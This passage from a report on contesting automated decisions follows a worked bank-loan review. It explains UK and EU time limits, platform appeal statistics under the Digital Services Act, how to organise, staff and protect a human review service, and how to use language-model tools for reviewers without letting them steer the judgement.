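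The acknowledgement should include the deadline, a contact, and a question about whether anything is about to happen because of the decision. Palmer had volunteered the date for the van, but many people wouldn't think to.

### The one-month limit

A UK organisation must act on a request without undue delay and within one month. The month starts when the organisation receives the request or, if it had to ask for proof of identity, when that proof arrives. In Palmer's case, the bank treated 18 November as the deadline.

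It could have extended the limit by two further months, to 18 January 2027, if the complexity or number of her requests made this necessary. It would have had to tell her about the extension and the reasons for it before the first month ended. Only requests from the same person count towards the number, so a backlog of other customers' requests is not a ground for extension.

The time limit also still applies while a reviewer waits for more evidence. The law allows a pause when an organisation needs help to identify the data that someone wants a copy of, but not for reviews. A reviewer who needs another year of accounts should therefore ask for them in the first few days.

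A review is free. The bank may charge a reasonable fee or refuse only if it can prove that a request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". A second request with new evidence would rarely be either.

### Suspending the decision's effects

None of the UK safeguards expressly requires an organisation to suspend a decision during a review. Often there is nothing to suspend. A bank, for example, can't lend Palmer £9,000 provisionally, but it can keep her application open so that she doesn't have to start again if the review goes in her favour.

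Other decisions cause harm for as long as they remain in force. The European Data Protection Board reported that Uber drivers lost their income from the company while it blocked their accounts. According to Xinhua, the Dutch regulator's deputy chair said Uber had blocked them "without warning". When a decision can wait, the simplest protection is to warn people first. Calder Bank could tell a customer about a lower credit limit ten days before it took effect and keep the old limit in place if the customer objected.

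A warning would defeat the purpose of a fraud freeze, but the bank can ease the freeze afterwards. Easing it is worthwhile if

p × H > (1 − p) × L

where p is the chance that the freeze is wrong, H is the harm that easing it would prevent if so, and L is the likely loss if the freeze is right. Suppose a third of challenged freezes are wrong and a review takes two days. Releasing £100 for food and travel would spare a wrongly frozen customer £240 in lost work and late fees, an average benefit of £80 per challenge. In the other cases the £100 might go to a fraudster, an average loss of £67. Releasing the whole £2,000 balance might spare the customer £300, an average benefit of £100, but the average loss would be £1,333.

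The bank should therefore release some of the money. The calculation understates the case for this, because £100 matters more to someone who can't buy food than to a bank. But the desk must keep a freeze in place if a court order or another law requires it.

### Cases that need an answer in hours

A month's wait is tolerable for most loans, but a courier who earns £500 a week and loses access to a delivery app would be more than £2,000 worse off by the end of it. With the two-month extension, the total loss would be about £6,500.

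The EU's Platform Work Directive sets shorter time limits for people who work through apps. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer a request for review in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct the decision within two weeks of making it, or pay compensation if it can't.

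Read literally, those last two limits can require a correction before the reply is due. Suppose a platform suspends a driver on 1 March and the driver objects on 8 March. The reply would be due by 22 March, but the platform would have to correct a wrongful suspension by 15 March. To be safe, it would have to finish the review within a week of the objection.

Most drivers can't rely on national versions of these rules yet. Only four member states wrote the directive into their own law by the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, 2026). The European Commission has urged the others to do so "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

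Two weeks is still too long for someone who can't pay this week's rent. An organisation can set its own targets according to what waiting costs:

| Case | What waiting costs | First action | Full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen bank account | Rent, food, wages | Within four hours, consider releasing money for essentials | One day |
| Suspended pay or work account | Income, every day | Same day, consider restoring it | Two days |
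| Rejected job application | The job may go to someone else | Same day, ask the recruiter to hold a place | Before interviews end |
| Refused loan | Usually only delay | Keep the application open | Five working days |

These targets are suggestions, and the law may not require a review in every case. For example, the UK safeguards may not apply when Calder Bank freezes an account, because investigators study the account first, but a customer left without money still needs a fast answer.

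The caseworker who sorts requests also matches each one to a reviewer with the right knowledge. Palmer's request went to Imran Shah, an underwriter who knows how to read a sole trader's accounts, and it moved up the queue because of the van.

### Assembling the file

The caseworker divides the file into two parts. The evidence part holds Palmer's message and attachments, her application form, her bank statements and the credit bureau's list of payments. The system part holds the score, the points for each factor, the reasons in the refusal letter and the notes on how the scorecard works. The bureau's credit score goes there because software produced it too.

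The caseworker should add an index but no summary of the case. A reviewer who first read "applicant disputes a missed payment" would be inclined to assume the payment was missed. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also warns that too much data can overwhelm a reviewer. For example, the one payment that matters would be hard to find among five years of card transactions.

### The review

Shah read the evidence part on Wednesday 21 October. The bureau's list showed two card payments that were a few days late, which Palmer didn't dispute, and a third, due on 16 March, that she had apparently never made. Her bank statement showed a £58 payment to the card company on 12 March. In its letter, the card company said it had credited the money to another customer by mistake. Shah rang the company to confirm this, using the number on its website in case the letter was a forgery.

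He then checked whether Palmer could afford the loan. Repaying £9,000 over three years at 1% interest a month would cost her £299 a month. Her statements showed at least £450 to spare even in January, when she has the least work.

Before opening the system part, Shah recorded a provisional view:

> I recommend approving £9,000. Her March payment was on time. Two earlier payments were slightly late, but both have since been paid. She could afford the repayments in her worst month. I would reconsider if she had debts not shown here.

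The case system saved this note with a timestamp and locked it. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls having people decide before the software does "cognitive forcing", and the experiments described earlier give some reason to favour it. The authority also cites a 2021 study by Green and Chen, in which people were more likely to judge something a risk if they saw a risk score. Shah knew that the software had refused Palmer, but not whether she had missed the pass mark by 5 points or 200.

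A written view also gives the reviewer something to weigh against a precise number. In one of the Dutch authority's examples, an interviewer thinks a candidate lacks leadership qualities but starts to doubt this after learning that software gave the candidate a 9. The interviewer's judgement may be sound, but it is harder to explain than a score.

When Shah opened the system part, he saw Palmer's score of 542. He removed the missed payment on the test screen, and the score rose to 612, above the pass mark.

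Comparing the two views is more than checking whether they match, because the reason for a difference affects what the reviewer should do next:

| Comparison | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|
| Both refuse for the same reason | Checks that both aren't relying on the same wrong fact |
| Both refuse for different reasons | Tests each reason and gives the customer the ones that hold |
| Reviewer approves; the software used a wrong fact | Confirms the right fact and tests its effect |
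| Reviewer approves; the software lacked a fact | Explains why that fact changes the risk |
| Reviewer approves on the same facts | Looks for a specific flaw in the software's assessment, and gets a second opinion |

The last row needs the most caution. A reviewer who knows nothing the software didn't may simply be less accurate than the software.

It isn't always practical for reviewers to judge a case before seeing any of the software's output. A fraud investigator can't sensibly read 4,000 transactions without knowing which ones the software flagged. The screen could show the flagged transactions but hide the risk score, so the investigator still has to decide what they mean.

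Shah approved the loan and wrote his reasons. The 612 supported his decision but didn't make it for him.

### When a second reviewer is needed

Calder Bank could use a second reviewer when a mistake would be hard to undo, or when the first reviewer doubted a document, doubted their own conclusion, or disagreed with the software on the same facts. Palmer's case met none of these conditions.

If a type of case is serious enough to need a second signature, the bank should require one whether the reviewer upholds or overturns the decision. If only overturning required it, agreeing with the software would be less work than disagreeing, and busy reviewers would learn to agree. The Platform Work Directive goes further and protects the people who oversee automated decisions, and who may override them, from dismissal or discipline for doing so.

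The second reviewer should work from the same file without seeing the first one's conclusion. If each reviewer independently caught 40% of wrong decisions, at least one of them would catch 64% (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). If each wrongly voted to change 2% of correct decisions, almost 4% of correct decisions would get at least one such vote. Two people with the same training and file will tend to make the same mistakes, so the second reviewer would probably catch fewer additional errors than this calculation suggests.

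At Calder Bank, the head of the review desk should then settle the disagreements after reading both sets of reasons. The lending department can explain its rules, but if it had the deciding vote, it would be judging a complaint about its own refusal. A mixed team like the one the Dutch authority suggests would avoid some disputes, but its members would no longer judge independently.

### The reply and the corrected record

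The ICO's *Your rights relating to decisions being made about you without human involvement* says that someone who asks an organisation not to make an automated decision should get a written answer with reasons. Someone who asks for a review should get at least that. Shah's reply went out on Thursday 22 October:

> Dear Ms Palmer,
>
> I have reviewed your application and decided to lend you the £9,000 you asked for. This replaces our refusal of 12 October.
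>
> You told us that you paid your card bill in March, and you were right. [Card company] has confirmed that it credited your payment to another customer. Our software relied on a report that you had missed it. Without that entry you score 612, and our pass mark is 600. I also checked that you can afford the repayments.
>
> You do not need to apply again. Your loan agreement is attached.
>
> We have told [credit bureau] and [card company] about the mistake. Until they correct their records, other lenders may still see a missed payment. You are welcome to show them this letter.
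>
> Imran Shah, [direct number]

Palmer signed the agreement the next day and bought the van.

The bank still had to correct its data. It added the right payment history as a new entry and left the original decision record unchanged, since that record shows what data the software used on 12 October. It also marked the bureau's entry as wrong, because the bureau's next monthly update could otherwise have put the missed payment back.

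A reviewer may spot an error but not know how to correct it. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of a manager who gets an automated warning that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees at once that the warning is about the wrong person, but has never been told how to change anything in the system.

### If the data had been right

Suppose instead that Palmer really had missed the March payment. A building firm that owed her £6,800 had collapsed in February. She paid the card company in April, replaced the lost work by June, and sent Shah the liquidator's letter and her invoices. In this case, every figure in the scorecard is correct, and her score stays at 542.

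The case for lending to her depends on the fact that a score of 542 reflects an average risk. Suppose 12% of people with that score fail to repay, and the bank's pass mark corresponds to a risk of 8%. Perhaps 30% of these people had a single setback that is now over, and only 5% of them fail to repay, while the other 70% have continuing problems and 15% of them fail to repay. The scorecard doesn't distinguish between the two groups, but Shah has evidence that Palmer belongs to the first.

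To use discretion in Palmer's favour, Shah needs a reason to think she is a better risk than other people with her score. Sympathy for her bad luck isn't enough, because some of the people counted in the 12% had bad luck too. A real reviewer wouldn't have figures this neat, but would need the same kind of reason.

He still finds a problem, because after a difficult year her statements show only £210 to spare in her leanest month, and the loan would cost £299 a month. He therefore offers her £6,000 over four years, at £158 a month. She can accept and look for a cheaper van, or refuse. The software could not have produced this offer, since even full marks for a smaller loan would raise her score only to 552.

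Landau and colleagues defend this kind of flexibility in government decisions. They say that when a legal decision depends on whether a treatment is medically necessary, people must be able to present relevant facts that the software did not use. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens adds that developers can lose nuance when they turn a policy into code, and that a reviewer can restore it.

The objection to discretion is that it favours people who write good letters and lets reviewers act on their own prejudices. The Dutch authority accepts that discretion needs limits. Calder Bank could let reviewers lend below the pass mark only when documents show that a problem had a specific cause and has ended, and have them compare each exception with earlier ones. Reviewers should also ask everyone in this position what caused the problem, because an applicant who writes only "please reconsider" may have lost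 a customer too.

### AI help for the reviewer

Suppose a review takes an hour, with 20 minutes to assemble the file, 25 to read it and decide, and 15 to write the reply. If a language model cut the first and last steps to five minutes each, 180 reviews a month would take 105 hours instead of 180. The model could put documents in date order, translate a letter or find every mention of a particular payment.

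A model's summary could also lead the reviewer to repeat the scorecard's error. Given Palmer's whole file, a model might begin with "The applicant missed a card payment in March 2026 and now disputes this." That sentence presents the bureau's mistake as a fact and the evidence against it as a complaint. A ready-made refusal letter would be worse, because the reviewer would have to rewrite it to change the outcome.

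To keep the judgement separate, the bank should control what the model is given and when. While preparing the file, the model should have only the evidence part, without the score, the reasons or the outcome. It should link every figure to its source page and make no recommendation. The reviewer should open the original for any fact that could decide the case, and write the decision and reasons before asking the model to draft a letter from them. If the reviewer merely approves reasons supplied by the model, the review is as automated as the original decision.

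Banning such tools altogether could also make reviews less accurate. In the study of default judgments discussed earlier, reviewers generally did better with an AI tool than without one, and they were checking one specific requirement at a time. A narrow question such as "does any document show a payment to this card in March?" is safer than "should we uphold this refusal?", because the reviewer can check the answer in a minute.

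Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests testing reviewers through "mystery shopping", in which an organisation introduces misleading data or outputs to see whether reviewers notice. Calder Bank could put a false sentence in the summary of a practice case. If most reviewers repeated the false sentence in their reasons, the summaries would be doing more harm than good.

### If the person still disagrees

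If Shah had upheld the refusal, he should have told Palmer in his letter how to take the matter further. When an organisation doesn't act on a request, UK law requires it to explain why and to mention three options: a complaint to the organisation itself, a complaint to the regulator, and court action. The complaint to the organisation, a statutory route since June 2026, should go to someone who took no part in the review. A bank's customers can also use the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms.

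The regulator may not be much help to someone who needs a decision reconsidered quickly. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that the ICO faced a threat of legal action in June over accusations that it had ignored thousands of complaints. Critics compared its new way of sorting complaints to a "digital bin". If they are even partly right, many people will get a prompt reconsideration only through the organisation's own review.

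### Testing the procedure before launch

Landau and colleagues recommend using realistic cases to stress-test the ways to contest a decision before a system goes live, and again after any significant change. People in a trial should not end up worse off than under the old system.

Calder Bank could ask 20 volunteers to challenge an invented refusal. One might telephone in Polish, another might have no email, and a third might mention on the second page of a letter that the rent is due on Friday. The bank would then record how many requests reached a reviewer, how long each took and whether anyone noticed the rent deadline. Landau and colleagues also want an "off-ramp", a way to stop using the software if people turn out to be unable to challenge it. The bank would need to keep enough underwriters and a working manual process to continue lending with the scorecard switched off.

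## How to organise review and disclosure as one shared service

Imran Shah could approve Ruth Palmer's loan only because Calder Bank's lending department had agreed to accept his decisions and had software that could carry them out. An organisation has to arrange both before the first request arrives, and also decide where its reviewers will work.

### Where to put the reviewers

Calder Bank could leave reviews to each business unit, so that the lending department reviews loans and the fraud team reviews frozen accounts. It could instead move all its reviewers into one central team. Or it could use a hybrid, with a central service supplying the tools, rules and quality control while specialists in the units judge the cases.

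| | Reviewers in each unit | Central team | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Weak, because the reviewer's manager also runs the software | Strong | Strong only if the service directs the review work |
| Subject knowledge | Strong | Weak on unusual cases | Strong |
| Consistency | Poor between units | Good | Good if the service checks samples |
| Speed | Quick, unless the only reviewer is away | Slower to get files, easier to cover absences | Quick, if specialists can leave their other work |
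| Cost | Every unit buys its own tools | One set of tools, but many kinds of expert | One set of tools, plus time spent coordinating |

These ratings come from reasoning about how such teams work, and a measured comparison might change them. Subject knowledge probably deserves the most weight, because in the 2024 meta-analysis of people working with AI, adding a person improved on the software mainly when the person was already better at the task than the software. A central reviewer who has never read a sole trader's accounts would be independent of the lending department but might not have helped Palmer.

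Inconsistency is harder to notice because each unit sees only its own cases. Suppose the lending department accepted a letter from a card company as proof of payment, while the card team waited for the credit bureau to correct its file. The same mistake would then take two days to resolve in one department and two months in the other.

The bank doesn't have to use one arrangement for everything:

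| Decision | Suitable arrangement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refused loan or lower credit limit | Hybrid | The case needs an underwriter, and the two units should treat evidence alike |
| Frozen account | Fraud investigators, plus a central duty reviewer who can release money | The customer can't wait while a central team learns the case |
| Rejected job application | Central team with a recruitment specialist | The hiring manager has a stake in the result |
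| Suspension of an employee's pay | Central team or an outside reviewer | Colleagues in the unit know the employee |
| Refusal based on the wrong person's data | Central team | Checking an identity takes no knowledge of lending |

Even where investigators review cases, an investigator who froze an account shouldn't review that freeze. An organisation with only one kind of automated decision has little to share, so it could keep its reviewers in the unit that makes those decisions and ask someone outside it to read a sample of their cases.

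### What the units share

| Part | The shared service | The business unit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision register | Keeps it and checks for gaps | Supplies the facts about each decision |
| Notices | Writes and updates the templates | Confirms that the text is true |
| Requests | Runs one channel for every product | Passes on any request it receives |
| Case system | Runs it and stores the files | Supplies records and original documents |
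| Reviewers | Trains them and checks their work | Provides specialists and their time |
| Reporting | Counts cases in the same way everywhere | Explains its results and fixes faults |
| Criteria | Checks that they exist in writing | Sets them |
| Responsibility for the decision | Answers for the quality of the review | Answers for the decision and its effects |

A single request channel also has a legal benefit, because staff who handle every kind of request are more likely to recognise an objection to data processing than a lending clerk who sees one a year. A customer who writes "stop using my data like this" may be making a general objection under Article 21 of the UK GDPR. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal report for London's councils, explains that this right can apply to decisions that the special rules on automated decisions don't cover. When a customer objects, the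 organisation must stop the processing unless it can show compelling grounds to continue, and in practice a person has to judge whether those grounds exist.

The unit should keep setting the criteria because they apply to everyone. If the review desk applied its own standard of acceptable lending risk, people who complained would face different rules from people who didn't. The desk should still be able to report that a rule is producing bad refusals, and the lending department should have to answer in writing.

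The law usually holds the organisation as a whole responsible. Data protection law calls it the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use the personal data. Within Calder Bank, "the lending department is responsible" therefore means that a named manager answers to the board for the decision. The bank remains responsible to Palmer and the regulator whichever department made the mistake.

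This is more complicated in a corporate group. If the card business were a separate company, it could be the controller, and the company running the shared service could be its processor, handling data on its behalf. The two might instead be joint controllers. Shoosmiths advises organisations that can't clearly separate the roles to prepare for joint controllership by agreeing in writing who does what.

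### The precedent of online platforms

The largest working system of this kind operates under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs how online platforms treat users' content and accounts. Platforms must explain why they removed a post or restricted an account, according to the European Commission's *The impact of the Digital Services Act on digital platforms*. Each explanation, called a "statement of reasons", has to cite the law or the term of service the platform relied on. The Commission has published anonymised statements in a searchable database since September 2023.

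Users can complain to the platform free of charge. Article 20, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to have suitably qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints and bars them from using automation alone. A user who still disagrees can go to an outside dispute body. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, count eleven certified bodies, all currently free for users. The platform pays the costs even when it wins.

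In their first two years under the DSA, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Kieran Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* gives more recent figures, adding up the largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) gives figures up to September 2026 from Appeals Centre Europe, an outside appeals body based in Dublin.

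| Stage | Period | Cases | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal complaints with a published outcome | July to December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39.1%, in full or in part |
| Disputes decided by outside bodies | July to December 2025 | 7,770 | 85.5% |
| Disputes sent to Appeals Centre Europe | October 2025 to September 2026 | 43,000 | 74% of those where it could review the content |

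These percentages don't measure the platforms' overall error rates, because people choose which decisions to challenge. The internal rates also vary widely. The shopping site SHEIN reversed 93.5% of the complaints it decided and YouTube reversed 9.6%, but platforms define a complaint differently. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes, so the 39.1% excludes them.

Missing files probably explain much of the 85.5%. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026, the centre may rule for the user by default if a platform hasn't sent the disputed content within 30 days. Of its roughly 10,300 decisions, 7,378 were defaults. After seeing the content in the other cases, the centre overturned 1,714 platform decisions and upheld 1,193. The platforms therefore lost 59% of the cases in which it saw the content, or 88% of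 all cases including defaults.

The rise from 59% to 74% in the centre's later figures doesn't prove that the platforms got worse, because the mix of disputes also changed. Fraud and scams became the largest category of eligible disputes between April and September 2026. In the earlier period, the centre decided a small number of cases about suspected scams that a platform had left online, and it overturned the platform's decision in 80% of them.

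The problem is clearest for suspended accounts. By March 2026, the centre had received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but platforms had supplied the content in fewer than 150 of the cases it had decided. A default ruling doesn't necessarily restore an account, because the outside bodies' decisions don't bind the platforms. The centre also gets no consistent information on whether platforms carry out its decisions. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, lists the exchange of case information and the implementation of decisions among five problem areas.

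Sullivan and colleagues are more worried about fees, and argue that free disputes encourage quantity over quality. In a laboratory experiment in 2018 and 2019, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec found that outside dispute resolution made platforms' decisions more accurate. But complainants in the experiment paid a fee, which they got back only if they won, and the rulings were binding. The present system has neither feature. Sullivan and colleagues write from a partnership of online platforms, which pay for these disputes, and they call for more evidence.

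### What doesn't carry over to loans and jobs

Platforms are good evidence that standard reasons and a common complaint route can work at a huge scale, but weaker evidence about the quality of individual reviews. Reviewing each of those 45.3 million complaints for five minutes would take 3.8 million hours. Article 20 requires supervision by qualified staff but does not clearly require a person to consider each complaint afresh.

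The cases also differ in how hard they are to judge and to reverse. A moderator can often judge a post by comparing it with the platform's rules. Shah needed a bank statement, a letter and a telephone call, and he still had to predict whether Palmer would repay £9,000. A post can be restored in seconds, but an employer can't easily reverse its decision once it has given the job to someone else.

Calder Bank therefore shouldn't treat 39% as a normal overturn rate or a target. It also shouldn't copy the public database directly, because even an anonymised loan refusal could identify someone in a small town, but it could publish totals by reason.

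The platform figures also come from similar decisions about content, products and accounts, so they don't show whether one service can handle loans, frozen accounts and job applications equally well. The bank would be wise to start with two units and compare their results before adding others.

### What a unit must supply before launch

At Appeals Centre Europe, reviewers had to ask for the evidence after a dispute began, often without success. An organisation running its own service can require access beforehand. Before a unit switches on a new automated decision, it should give the service:

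- its register entry, including every other system that will receive the result
- the written criteria, and any discretion that reviewers have
- the reasons the software can give and how it selects them
- access to decision records, original documents and a test copy of the software
- the names of its specialists and the hours they can spend on reviews
- the name of the manager who answers for the decision
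- a way to pause the software and a manual process to replace it.

The service can then test the whole arrangement with an invented applicant. The software refuses the applicant, a reviewer overturns the refusal, and someone checks the next morning that the approval is still there. They check the next morning because many banks update their data at night, and an update could bring the refusal back. The organisation should delay the launch if the test fails.

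Once the decision is live, the unit's software and the service exchange short automatic messages about events:

| Event | Sender | What the recipient does |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse decision made | Unit | Stores the record and sends the outcome notice |
| Case closed or put on hold without a decision | Unit | Checks whether the person needs a notice |
| Change planned to the software, rules or data | Unit | Updates the notices and tells reviewers |
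| Review requested | Service | Keeps the records and halts any further step, such as debt collection |
| Effects paused | Service | Lifts or eases the decision and confirms the time |
| Decision replaced | Service | Changes the live system and confirms the result |

Messages can go missing, so the service should compare totals every day. If the lending system made 212 refusals on Tuesday and the service received 209 messages, three people may not have had a letter.

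The bank also needs a rule for files that don't arrive. If a customer contests a cut to their credit limit, the bank could reasonably restore the old limit until the card team finds the file. Automatically approving a loan would be too generous, because a missing log doesn't prove that the customer can afford £299 a month. The reviewer could instead go ahead with the customer's own evidence and report the delay to the unit's manager.

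### Making the reviewer's change take effect

A reviewer's decision sits in the case system, but the customer's loan, account or job application sits in the unit's system. Engineers call sending the change back "writing back". In Palmer's case it would work like this:

1. Shah records the approval, the amount and his reasons under the reference number of the refusal.
2. The service sends an instruction to the lending system, with a unique number, the status it expects to find ("refused") and the new status ("approved, £9,000").
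3. The lending system checks that the application still has the expected status. If Palmer had withdrawn it that morning, the system would reject the instruction and return the case to Shah.
4. The lending system records the approval as a new decision, prepares the loan agreement and blocks automatic updates from refusing the application again.
5. The service checks the status that Palmer would see on the bank's website. When it shows the approval, the letter can go out and the case can close.

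If the connection failed and the service sent the instruction twice, the lending system would recognise the unique number and wouldn't create a second loan. Waiting for the fifth step prevents Palmer from having an approval letter while the website shows "refused".

The block on automatic updates needs an end date. For Palmer's application, it could end when the bank pays out the loan. A customer whose credit limit Shah restored might lose their job a year later, and a permanent block would stop the bank from responding.

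Other systems may also have used the refusal. Suppose the card team's software deducts points from anyone the bank has refused a loan in the past 90 days. The bank could then refuse Palmer a credit card in November because of a decision it withdrew in October. The register entry must therefore list the other systems that receive the result. The service should send the change to all of them and keep the case open until each one confirms it.

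### Protecting reviewers from pressure

Under the hybrid, Shah might spend three days a week granting loans for the lending department and two reviewing its refusals. His lending manager could then punish him for overturning too many. The simplest protection is to have the head of the review desk control and appraise his review work, while the lending manager appraises only his lending work. Shah also shouldn't review refusals made by a scorecard he helped design.

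The ICO expects reviewers to be independent and able to influence senior decisions. Its guidance, *Human review*, says that job descriptions and the wider organisation should reflect the reporting lines. At Calder Bank, the head of the desk could report to the chief compliance officer rather than the head of lending, so that the desk would not have to criticise its own boss. The head of the desk could also have the right to take a dispute to the board's risk committee.

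A review form can also put pressure on the reviewer to agree with the software. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), which discusses a checklist from the European Data Protection Supervisor, warns that disagreeing with software may require more justification than agreeing with it. Calder Bank should ask Shah to fill in the same fields and write an explanation of the same length whether he upholds a refusal or overturns it.

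Charging each unit for the service by the number of adverse decisions it makes avoids giving it a reason to discourage reviews or put pressure on reviewers, because it can lower its bill only by refusing fewer people. If units paid for every review, they could save money by making the right to a review harder to find. If they paid only when a reviewer overturned a decision, they would have a reason to prevent mistakes but also to put pressure on reviewers. Charging by adverse decisions could encourage a few unwise approvals, but at a pound or two per refusal the incentive would be tiny compared with the cost of a bad loan.

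Independence can also protect bad reviewers. The ICO wants organisations to be able to review cases again if, for example, there is "one rogue human reviewer". A unit that thinks a reviewer got something wrong should put its objection in the case file before the customer receives the answer, so that a second reviewer can consider it. After Palmer has bought the van, the lending department's objection can change the guidance for later cases but shouldn't affect her loan.

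### The power to pause a system

A reviewer may find a fault that is still causing refusals. DLA Piper advises organisations to decide who can pause a system and how quickly. If only a committee that meets monthly can do so, Calder Bank could refuse another 6,000 people before the committee acts.

A pause needn't stop all lending. The software could continue to approve applications while people decided those it would have refused, unless the fault might also be causing wrong approvals. At 6,000 refusals a month, people would have about 200 applications to decide each day, which would take 33 hours at ten minutes each. Four or five underwriters could manage this for a week or two.

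The head of the review desk could have the power to order such a pause for 48 hours without permission. The lending department could ask the risk committee to end it early, and only the committee could extend it. The ICO suggests agreeing in advance how long the substitute process will run, so developers have time to repair the system. The desk shouldn't be able to change the scorecard itself during the pause, because it would then have to review decisions made under its own rules.

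Some managers will object that a reviewer who sees a few complaints could halt a profitable product by mistake. The time limit reduces that risk, and the bank could also require written evidence of a fault that affects more than one person. Requiring proof of the fault's full extent would be too strict, since finding everyone affected may take weeks.

### What to require from suppliers

If Calder Bank buys its scoring software, it must get much of the launch information from the supplier. Shoosmiths points out that UK law has no general equivalent of the EU AI Act to make companies in the supply chain share information, so buyers must write their requirements into the contract.

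| What the supplier provides | What the service needs it for |
|---|---|
| Intended use, limits and known kinds of failure | Training reviewers and deciding which cases need extra care |
| Logs that let the bank reconstruct a decision | Preparing the reviewer's file |
| Main factors behind each output | Writing notices and testing objections |
| Controls to override a result or pause the software | Carrying out reviewers' decisions |
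| Advance notice of changes | Updating notices, tests and training |
| Help with audits, incidents and regulators' questions | Answering a challenge that goes outside the bank |

The buyer should test these items before signing. A supplier may truthfully describe an "override button" that changes the result on the screen but doesn't send the new result to the lending system. DLA Piper also warns against relying on the supplier's documents alone, because the buyer controls the reviewers' time, training and targets.

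A 2020 Court of Appeal ruling on South Wales Police's use of facial recognition shows what can happen when a supplier won't cooperate. The manufacturer had refused, for commercial reasons, to release details needed to test for bias. The judges found this understandable, but said it did not enable the force to meet its own equality duty, which it couldn't delegate. That duty applies to public bodies, so a council buying software to allocate housing could face the same claim, though a bank wouldn't.

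### Whether an organisation can outsource reviews

The ICO's guidance allows an organisation to pay another company to carry out reviews. The organisation remains responsible and must check that the reviews take place at the right stage and as it directed. The UK right is to human intervention "on the part of the controller", so an outside reviewer has to act for the organisation and have the power to change its decision.

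The software's supplier is a poor choice of reviewer because each refusal it overturns might suggest a fault in its own product. The ICO also expects suppliers and users of AI systems to keep separate review processes. An unconnected firm doesn't have this conflict of interest, although it may still want to please the client so that its contract is renewed.

Paying the firm per case would reward reviews as brief as Cigna's. Calder Bank could instead pay by the hour, send the firm some practice cases with known errors, and have its own staff repeat a sample of real reviews without seeing the firm's answers. The contract should also give the bank the full case files, so that it can defend decisions after the contract ends.

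Outsourcing makes most sense for work the bank needs only occasionally, such as casework in Polish or reviews of frozen accounts on Sunday nights. The outside reviewer of a frozen account would need access to the fraud team's evidence and the authority to release money for food, because a company that could only take a message and promise a call on Monday would not be reviewing the decision.

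## Staffing the service, measuring it and correcting the decisions it missed

A shared service needs enough reviewers to give each case proper attention. It also has to find wrong decisions that nobody challenged, which is harder because most people who receive a wrong decision never complain.

### How many reviewers the service needs

Suppose a lender slightly smaller than Calder Bank makes 60,000 adverse decisions a year, and 4% of the people affected ask for a review. At 90 minutes each, including phone calls and correcting the data, those 2,400 reviews take 3,600 hours.

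A reviewer contracted for 37.5 hours a week is paid for 1,950 hours a year. Holidays, illness and training take up perhaps 450 of those. If meetings, practice cases and quality checks use 40% of the remaining 1,500, each reviewer has 900 hours for cases, and the lender needs four reviewers.

| Share challenged | Reviews a year | Hours | Reviewers | Open cases at a two-week turnaround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
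| 2% | 1,200 | 1,800 | 2 | 46 |
| 4% | 2,400 | 3,600 | 4 | 92 |
| 8% | 4,800 | 7,200 | 8 | 185 |
| 12% | 7,200 | 10,800 | 12 | 277 |

The last column comes from Little's law, a result from the study of queues:

L = λ × W

Here L is the average number of open cases, λ is the average number that arrive each week, and W is the average number of weeks a case stays open. With 2,400 requests a year, about 46 arrive each week, so a two-week turnaround means about 92 open cases. The law applies to any queue that isn't growing or shrinking over the long run.

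Managers can also spot delays early by dividing the number of open cases by the number closed each week. If the desk has 200 open cases and closes 46 a week, the average wait is heading towards 4.3 weeks, or about 30 days, and many customers will wait longer than the one month that UK law normally allows.

The usual 46 requests a week would take up all of four reviewers' time. If a badly worded letter brought in 150 requests in one week, they would never clear the extra 104. With a fifth reviewer, the desk could close about 58 cases a week and clear the backlog in nine weeks. The lender could recover faster by training a few underwriters to help when needed.

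The 4% is the least certain number in this calculation. The ICO's draft impact assessment lists the time spent on people's requests as a cost but doesn't estimate how many requests to expect. Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal, and the appeal rate in a large US health programme has reached 11.5%, so 12% is plausible. A new service could start from the number of complaints its business units already receive and recalculate after three months.

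### Whether AI-written appeals are raising volumes

Complaint bodies in several countries report sharp increases in complaints and partly attribute them to AI. The Australian Financial Complaints Authority received more than 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, 23% more than a year earlier, according to Capital Brief. The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload* reports a similar trend in employment disputes, with a 70% increase over three years. The European Ombudsman (2026) handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, up from 2,264 the year before. It believes the increase is partly because AI tools suggest the office to people who want help with the EU administration.

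These figures don't separate the effect of AI from other causes. *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) also mentions housing reform and greater awareness of consumer rights. For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum obtained monthly figures from UK complaint bodies and found a recent upsurge, but acknowledges that direct research evidence is limited. The figures also come from outside bodies that handle many kinds of dispute, so they don't show how many people will ask a bank to review an automated refusal.

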